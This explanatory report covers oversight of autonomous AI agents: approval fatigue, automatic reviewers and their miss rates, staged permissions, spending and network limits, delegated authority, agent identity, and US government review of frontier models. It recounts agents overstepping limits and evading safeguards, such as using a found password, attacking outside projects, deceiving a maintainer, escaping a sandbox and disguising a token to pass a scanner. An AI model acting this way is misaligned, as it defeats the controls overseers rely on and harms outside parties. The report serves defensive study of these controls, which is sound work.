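A basic weakness of propose and wait is approval fatigue, where people who have to approve many harmless actions stop reading them. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the actions are safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

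Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. In this mode, an automatic reviewer (a model or classifier) approves or stops the agent's actions in place of a person. At first only Team customers could use auto mode, and an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

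Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and make edits within the project without review. For other actions, such as running commands, a fast check blocks the action if in doubt, and a slower check reconsiders each block and can overrule it. The checks use the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page can sway them. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person.

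| Material used to test the reviewer | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly stopped 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | Missed 7% |

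The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the reviewer missed 81% of risky actions in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks.

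In the study with paid testers, the reviewer stopped 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

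People pay attention when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Carefully reviewing one plan may therefore be worth more than approving a hundred single commands.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask in only three. In a separate test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent exceeding its instructions.

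OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits. So actions within those limits never go to the reviewer, however harmful they are. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's usually receives what the agent has read. This material can help it interpret a request, but can also expose it to hidden instructions.

In a test for which Anthropic hired it, Trajectory Labs found that 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, while none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewers probably explain little of this gap, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even without a reviewer. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

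On 10 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers, through the app's default settings and design, to switch Codex from full access to Auto-review. The switch reduces the agent's freedom, which makes sense for these customers in particular because their models refuse less and so are less likely to stop on their own. But it was optional, so a dishonest customer could keep full access.

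### A promotion rule for four weeks

Suppose Tallow Security, the fictional testing firm, wants a coding agent to maintain the program that produces its client reports. Before the work starts, the firm writes down what the agent has to do to earn each new permission.

| Week | Permission | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read only: answer 30 questions about the code | At least 27 correct answers |
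| 2 | Propose and wait: suggest 60 changes | Developers accept at least 54, and catch at least four of five bad suggestions planted by the founder |
| 3 | Act freely within a list: edit project files and run tests, with no network | 240 tasks with no serious error, and developers undo no more than 12 changes |
| 4 | Act under an automatic reviewer: also install software and upload work for review | 240 tasks with no serious error, and the reviewer stops at least 19 of 20 planted dangerous commands |

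Tallow counts it as a serious error if the agent tries to destroy data the firm can't restore, send client data or passwords outside the firm, use a login nobody gave it for the task, switch off a safety check, or report a test it didn't run. Failed and blocked attempts count too, because they show what the agent would have done if nothing had stopped it.

One serious error moves the agent back a step immediately, and it has to repeat that step in full. If client data has left the firm, the agent goes back to read-only access and Tallow replaces its passwords. A new model or a new tool also moves the agent back one step.

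In the first week, the agent answers 28 questions correctly. In the second, the developers accept 56 of its changes and catch four of the planted ones. On Thursday of the third week, after 150 clean tasks, a test fails because it needs the password to a database on the same computer. The agent finds one in an old settings file and uses it, the test passes, and nothing breaks.

Anthropic's incident log describes a similar case in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Tallow treats the password incident as a serious error because the same login opens client records. It returns the agent to the propose-and-wait stage and moves the password out of its reach. In the fourth week, the agent repeats the 60 suggestions and passes. By the end of the month, the agent is ready to try the list again, one step below where Tallow had hoped it would be.

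Even if the agent had finished all 240 tasks cleanly, its serious error rate could still have been up to 1.25% by the rule of three, or three serious errors in the following week. Tallow can accept that risk in the fourth week, when it can reverse most mistakes and the reviewer should catch some of the rest. It couldn't accept that risk if the agent were sending reports to clients at night, so it would need stronger evidence before letting the agent do that job unattended.

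### When a good record stops counting

Like a clean record from a pilot program, an agent's good record applies only to the conditions that produced it, including its model, tools and work. In Daybreak, OpenAI already limits how far approval carries over: according to its help page, access to GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't automatically extend a customer's approval to other models. Starting with Terra, an API request that doesn't name an access tier gets standard safeguards, whereas earlier models defaulted to the customer's highest tier.

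Returning an agent to the lowest permission level after every model update would be wasteful, since a new model is often better. A firm can instead save the agent's past tasks and rerun them on the new version in a safe copy of its systems. Tallow could repeat its 240 tasks this way within hours and look for new kinds of error. This works less well for prompt injection because, as the browser tests showed, resisting old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

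New tools expose an agent to new risks even if the model stays the same. Trajectory Labs found that attacks succeeded at different rates depending on whether the agent received text from its tools or worked from browser screenshots. When Anthropic connected Claude Code to Chrome in December 2025, an agent that a user had come to trust with editing local files could also read web pages, where strangers can leave instructions for it.

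Hundreds of good code changes are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to pay invoices. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's API, and it is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code and undo changes. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

A record of human approvals may be even weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, five of them dangerous, and its user has a 13.6% chance of catching each dangerous one, the rate found in Anthropic's study. The chance that the user catches none of them, leaving the agent with a spotless record, is 0.864⁵, or about 48%. If the user is tired and catches only 5%, that chance rises to 77%.

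Tallow's planted suggestions help with this because they test the developers as well as the agent. If developers catch 80% of the planted suggestions and reject four of the agent's own proposals as dangerous, Tallow can estimate that the agent made about five dangerous ones and that one got through. With only five planted suggestions, the estimate is rough, but it gives the firm a reason to look for the one it missed.

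## Controls for agents whose actions no person reviews

A person who approves an agent's actions may notice that a supplier's name on an invoice is slightly wrong, or ask what a vague instruction meant. They also work slowly, which limits how much can go wrong in an hour, and they can explain afterwards why they allowed a payment. An automatic reviewer can provide some of these protections, but a firm that leaves an agent to work overnight needs other controls to provide the rest.

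The table lists ten controls that can do so and shows how they would apply to Tallow Security, the invented testing firm, which now wants an agent to rent test servers and send reports to clients at night.

| What a person supplied | Substitute control | How Tallow could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing oddities | Review of whole action sequences | A second model reads the night's actions as they build up and can pause the agent |
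| Noticing oddities | Logs | The agent's actions go into a record that it can't alter |
| Settling ambiguity | Narrow scope | The instructions list the systems the agent may touch and rule out all others |
| Settling ambiguity | Agent identity and delegated authority | The hosting company can check what the founder allowed this agent to do |
| Slowing things down | Spending and rate limits | The agent can spend $50 a night and make 200 requests an hour |
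| Slowing things down | Short-lived credentials | Each login expires after an hour |
| Slowing things down | Outbound network limits | The agent can connect only to the hosting company and the email service |
| Slowing things down | A hold on irreversible actions | Reports wait in a queue until someone reads them in the morning |
| Bearing responsibility | A stop and undo procedure | One command halts the agent and cancels its logins, and backups restore its files |
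| Bearing responsibility | A named responsible person | The founder receives the alerts and answers for the results |

Several of these controls depend on each other. A stop command is useless if nobody receives the alert that it is needed, and logs help only if someone reads them.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent has a probability p of making a serious error in each action, and the errors are independent. It completes one action safely with probability 1 − p and N actions with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

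chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Number of actions | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 actions will seem reliable to someone who watches it for ten minutes. If it acts every 20 seconds for eight hours overnight, it takes 1,440 actions and has about a 76% chance of making at least one serious error.

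To keep the risk of an error over 1,000 actions down to 1%, Tallow would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, it would have to see about 300,000 actions without an error to be confident of that rate, and few firms can test an agent for that long.

Controls reduce the number of errors that cause harm. If a control stops 90% of serious errors, the rate of harmful errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% of actions, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 actions falls from 63% to about 10%. Adding another control that stops 90% of the remaining errors would lower that chance to about 1%. But if both controls are models that misread the same instruction, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. Combining different kinds of control is therefore better. A spending limit, for example, stops a large payment even if no model detects the mistake.

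Real errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands its task may send 200 wrong emails one night and none the next. For a given average error rate, clustering means fewer bad nights but more damage on each. Rate limits help most on those nights because they give someone time to intervene after the fifth wrong email instead of the 200th.

### Delegated authority

The easiest way to give an agent access to a service is to let it use its owner's login. The service then can't tell the agent from the owner, and the agent can do everything the owner can. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes an alternative in which the service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that it has permission for the actions it tries to take.

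At Tallow, this could work as follows:

1. The founder signs in to the hosting company's website, which establishes who she is.
2. She creates a digital authorisation for one particular agent, allowing it to rent up to two servers before 7 a.m.
3. The agent sends this authorisation with its request for a server.
4. The hosting company checks that the authorisation is genuine and still valid, that it belongs to this agent, and that it covers the request.
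5. The company provides the server and records both the agent and the founder. If the agent asks for a third server, the company refuses.

People already grant permissions to software, such as when they let a calendar app read their appointments. South and colleagues think agents could use a similar mechanism, but that it needs more care because agents are more capable and act on their own. A calendar app's owner can predict what a permission will lead to because the app does the same few things every day, whereas an agent might use permission to rent a server in ways its owner never considered.

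Payments need an extra safeguard, because an agent could use a real approval for the wrong purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction, so an agent approved to buy a $40 cable can't use that approval to buy a $400 phone.

The paper proposes its own protocol, which also enforces limits on each transaction and on the total. The protocol reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential. Reserving it first matters when several copies of an agent share a budget. Suppose $100 remains and two copies each request $80 at once. A system that only checks the balance would approve both requests, and the agents would spend $160. A system that reserves the first $80 before considering the second request would refuse it, because only $20 is left.

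Delegation shows that someone permitted an action, but the action may still be a bad idea. The hosting company can confirm that Tallow's agent may rent a server, but it can't tell whether Tallow needs one. Delegation also works only with services that check for it. If a website lets anyone open an account, an agent can pose as a person and avoid the check.

### Identifying the agent

A service that has trouble with an agent needs to know which agent it is and whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes three measures that can help. Identity binding confirms a person's or organisation's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. Certification gives some assurance about how the agent behaves. An agent ID holds such information about a single instance, or running copy, of an agent.

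The ID has to identify a single instance of a model because thousands of customers may run the same model for different purposes. If one instance floods a website with requests, the site's operator can block it or complain to its owner without blocking other customers' instances. The owner's identity doesn't have to be public. The operator could know only that a trusted company has checked it and can reveal it in an investigation, much as the police can trace a number plate to a car's owner but other motorists can't.

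Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents are not legal entities, so a court can't fine one. Linking the agent to a person or company gives an injured party someone to approach first, even if that person or company turns out not to be fully responsible.

An agent's identity is harder to verify than a person's. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that an agent may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so its behaviour doesn't reliably identify it. Standards bodies have mostly chosen to treat agents as workloads (running programs) instead of as users. The system that runs an agent gives it a certificate, and some proposed credentials also name the person or organisation that owns the agent.

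### From API keys to workload identity

Anthropic is moving its verified security customers from API keys to workload identity federation, which Tallow adopted when it joined the Cyber Verification Program. Anyone who copies an API key can use it, but federation requires the customer's server to prove which software is making the request before it receives a short-lived credential.

Under the rules in force until 15 December, a thief who copies a key on the day Tallow creates it can use it for up to seven days. If the new credential lasts an hour, the thief can use it for at most an hour and would have to control Tallow's server to get another.

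Anthropic can use workload identity to tell which organisation's program is calling the model, but not which employee gave the agent its task or what the agent then does on other networks. Two controls partly address these gaps. Anthropic limits outgoing network connections in its two higher tiers, and it requires a company officer to sign off on an application to serve clients, which gives the officer a personal reason to find out what the agent does unsupervised.

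### What happened when AISI left the network open

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows what can happen when several of these controls are missing. AISI was testing seven models on practice networks. In ten of the 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

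Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, so these rates are weak evidence of how the agents behave in ordinary use. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

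AISI attributes the agents' behavior partly to several missing controls. The agents had access to the open internet, although they only needed to download tools. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to complete within its scope. A person asked to approve the first odd step might have spotted that mistake.

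AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Reading a few transcripts might not have revealed it sooner, because a random sample of three of the 122 runs had a 77% chance of containing no unauthorised action.

One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. This is a problem for agent identity, because an account that one instance creates and another uses no longer shows which instance took an action.

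AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also says containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. This principle also applies to a firm that has never seen its agent misbehave.

### How GPT-6 Astra interpreted silence

AISI followed the incident with an experiment in which other AI models simulated the internet, so the agents could not reach real systems. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave agents hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. An agent failed the test if it attacked an outside software project to solve the challenge.

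GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, and they think Astra sometimes behaved this way because it recognised that it was in a simulation. But the rates are too low because some runs ended before the agent had time to finish an attack.

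OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both results can be right, since few office tasks resemble a hacking challenge after several failed attempts. A firm should therefore test an agent on the hardest jobs the agent will do alone, as well as on typical ones.

Souly and colleagues also tested models with nobody there to settle ambiguities. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early tests, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received a standard automated message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission.

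Asking was the right thing to do, but the automated reply made it useless. An operator could easily change that reply to say that nobody is available and that the agent must not do anything that requires permission. AISI didn't test this, but it tested a similar change. The original instructions listed the networks in scope. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, Astra attacked outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

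One sentence prevented most of the violations without hindering any legitimate work. But with only 49 runs, the true rate of violations with the sentence in place could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, which is far too high for an agent that can reach real systems.

AISI has since tested more models in the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of them sometimes took unauthorised actions, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. Some models that stopped short of an attack explained that they considered it harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. The researchers treat these explanations as only indicative, because the reasoning was often mixed or hard to interpret. If an agent behaves well only because of practical obstacles, its clean record is a reason to keep them in place.

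### The Australian Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, Help Net Security reports.

An undo procedure is little help when an agent leaks a confidential file. The owner can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can reverse a leak once an outsider has read the file. The owner may not even notice the leak, because the file is still there. The agent's operator has to prevent leaks by limiting which addresses the agent can reach.

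OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. That number doesn't show how serious the cases were. Logs matter because OpenAI could not have known which organisations to inform without records of what its agents did.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

OpenAI had already seen how much persistence can change an agent's behaviour. In spring 2026, it gave some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when staff used it.

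In one internal test, based on a public contest, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's own rules, which were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox should have blocked this. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results.

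A person could have settled the conflict between the two instructions in seconds. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen the new technique. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. This leak did little harm, but if the entry had contained a client's secrets, OpenAI could not have taken those back either.

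In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a scanner detected a login token and blocked one attempt, the model disguised the token to get past the scanner. It openly explained what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. An agent that keeps trying is also more likely to get past a barrier that works most of the time, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. If a barrier has an independent 1% chance of failing at each attempt, an agent that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

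OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that models tended to forget them during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
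- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI tested the monitor by putting the model back into a few situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access for staff. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

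The evidence supports a cautious return, but OpenAI gave no figures for how many actions the monitor caught, missed or wrongly stopped. The "low severity" label also seems too mild in some cases. In one case the monitor missed, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but it still shows what the model would do if it had access.

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem and expects staff to pause the activity if a serious violation is likely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. An agent that acts every 20 seconds can take 90 more actions in that time. Such monitoring can shorten an incident, but only a hold or a network limit can stop the first harmful action.

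### Training without the internet

Models can also take unauthorised actions during training, when they practise tasks with tools, often with no person watching. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

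On 20 September, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI found that an agent in training had got past its restrictions and reached another company's chatbot. (NDTV gives the date as 2 September.) The training environment should have had no internet access, though OpenAI had left some connections in place for purposes such as logging and authentication. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with no internet access.

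OpenAI had good evidence for such a strict rule, because even the few narrow connections left as a compromise gave agents something to attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI set its own agents to attack the training systems, and that they found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines, simulated computers meant to isolate them, and found a way to send messages between environments that should have been separate. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found several more.

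Because models still need to learn how to use the web, OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise searching and browsing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. It plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said how good they would have to be.

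### Which limits cost least

One objection is that people use agents to save themselves work, and these limits remove much of that benefit. An agent that can't reach the live internet can't book a train or read this morning's security warning. If it has to wait for a person before each important step, it may be no faster than the person.

OpenAI's experience supports part of this objection. The company reports that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI could accept this because a stored copy of the web is good enough for most training. A stored copy would not work for a customer whose agent answers emails or compares prices.

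The objection does not apply equally to all limits. Several impose almost no burden, and a firm has little excuse for leaving them out. Writing "anything not listed is out of scope" takes a few seconds. Naming a responsible person and keeping logs take little effort, and neither prevents the agent from doing anything useful. Setting up short-lived credentials takes some engineering work, but afterwards the agent can do everything it could do with a permanent key. A spending limit set a little above normal use interferes only on days when use is unusually high.

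A list of permitted network addresses takes more work, because someone has to work out what the agent needs and update the list when that changes. This is easy for narrow jobs like that of Tallow's night agent, which needs only two services. Programming agents often need little outside access too. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The work is greatest for research agents, because nobody can predict every website that might be useful.

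The burden of a hold depends on how many actions are irreversible. If six of Tallow's 1,440 nightly actions are emails to clients, someone can read them in 20 minutes the next morning, and the clients get their reports a few hours later. In an emergency, an action held for review may come too late. An agent that finds malicious software on a laptop at 3 a.m. shouldn't leave it connected until the office opens. The firm can avoid the delay by letting the agent take a reversible step, such as disconnecting the laptop from the network, and holding only the decision to erase it.

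Reviewing whole sequences of actions is one of the more expensive controls, because a second system must follow everything the agent does. It also interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt less. The expense is easier to justify for an agent that works for days with broad access than for one that sorts photographs.

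Some jobs require actions that these limits forbid. If Tallow wanted an agent to test a hospital's live systems overnight, it would have to let the agent attack them, and a mistake might be impossible to undo if it stopped a machine that a patient depended on. Tallow should pay a tester to watch the agent throughout that job.

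## Who decides who gets access

Until June 2026, AI developers largely decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. The US government tested some models before release. Under agreements announced in May, developers often gave versions with safeguards reduced or removed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST (NIST, 2026). In June, the government also began to influence who could use the finished models.

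### The order of 2 June

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that worries about American competitiveness led the White House to postpone a signing ceremony planned for 21 May. The final order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

The text of the order, in The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary process:

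1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together select the partners who get early access.

In the text, the 30-day period ends when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. CyberScoop and other outlets described it instead as a period before public release. A developer that used all 30 days and then gave only partners access for two weeks would release the model publicly after about six weeks.

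The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, but that limit applies only to the powers in one of its sections. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On the evening of 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government directed it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

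The department used export controls, which restrict which foreign people and countries may receive sensitive technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as a new use of those powers. The controls were poorly suited to the problem because the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic understood that the bypass was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The company complied, but argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, because no developer can yet prevent every bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if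 a law set out a fair and transparent process.

The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Cooperating with a voluntary review therefore did not guarantee that Anthropic could keep the model on the market.

### Two limited releases, then the public

The government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that day that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than safeguards that strangers could attack.

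On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The company had rated the model below its Critical level and wanted a broad release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien reports that the administration approved the customers, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it approved them one by one.

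These accounts differ on whether the government had to approve access, which would give it a veto, or was only sent a list. A veto seems more likely, because in the same post OpenAI objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, and it would have had little reason to object to sending officials a list.

CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers got it. The public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

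### Was the June action justified?

There is a good argument for letting a government intervene. A developer earns money from releasing a model but suffers only part of the harm if a criminal uses it to shut down a power grid. Intelligence agencies may also know about planned attacks that the developer can't see. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the secrecy of the process but accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades.

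Anthropic had also given officials reason to worry. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect described Mythos as a cyber weapon. An official who believed that warning could reasonably want to act quickly on a report that someone had bypassed the public version's safeguards.

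The public evidence about this bypass doesn't support the shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook now at the AI security company Corridor, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic's tests of other models gave a similar result. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extremely strong.

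Stamos can't speak for a whole industry, and the government may have had evidence that neither he nor Anthropic saw. Still, a government that takes a product away from millions of people should at least give the company its reasons in writing.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued, so some people might suspect a political motive. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against this, because OpenAI had a less contentious relationship with the administration and still had to delay its release. However, OpenAI could negotiate before launching its model, while Anthropic had to comply immediately after launching its own.

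A shared scale for judging jailbreaks would make such decisions easier to check. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria. If the government had used a published scale, it could have said which score it considered too high, and Anthropic could have disputed that score without seeing secret intelligence.

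### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework required by the June order was complete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. The tests and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The White House also decided to keep the framework itself private, although it is unclassified.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework was expected to include rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for models that the government examines. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026). A small developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't easily plan a release because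 it isn't allowed to see the threshold.

The framework exempts models whose weights anyone can download, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays Axios' reporting. Review before release would matter most for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The exemption may do little harm while they trail the strongest closed models, but it will become harder to defend if they catch up.

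In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. She reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Axios reports, however, that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, took part in meetings.

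Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes the best case for secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence. A government would want to keep this information from its rivals.

That is a good reason to keep test results and methods secret, but not the rules for companies. De Mooy points out that export controls have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified, so a developer could tell whether the rules applied without learning how officials tested its product. The same approach could work for AI, although cyber skill is harder to quantify than key length.

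The White House's framework for testing AI models was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 4 October, President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Mandatory reporting could give officials better evidence for restricting a model, but it wouldn't settle who should have access.

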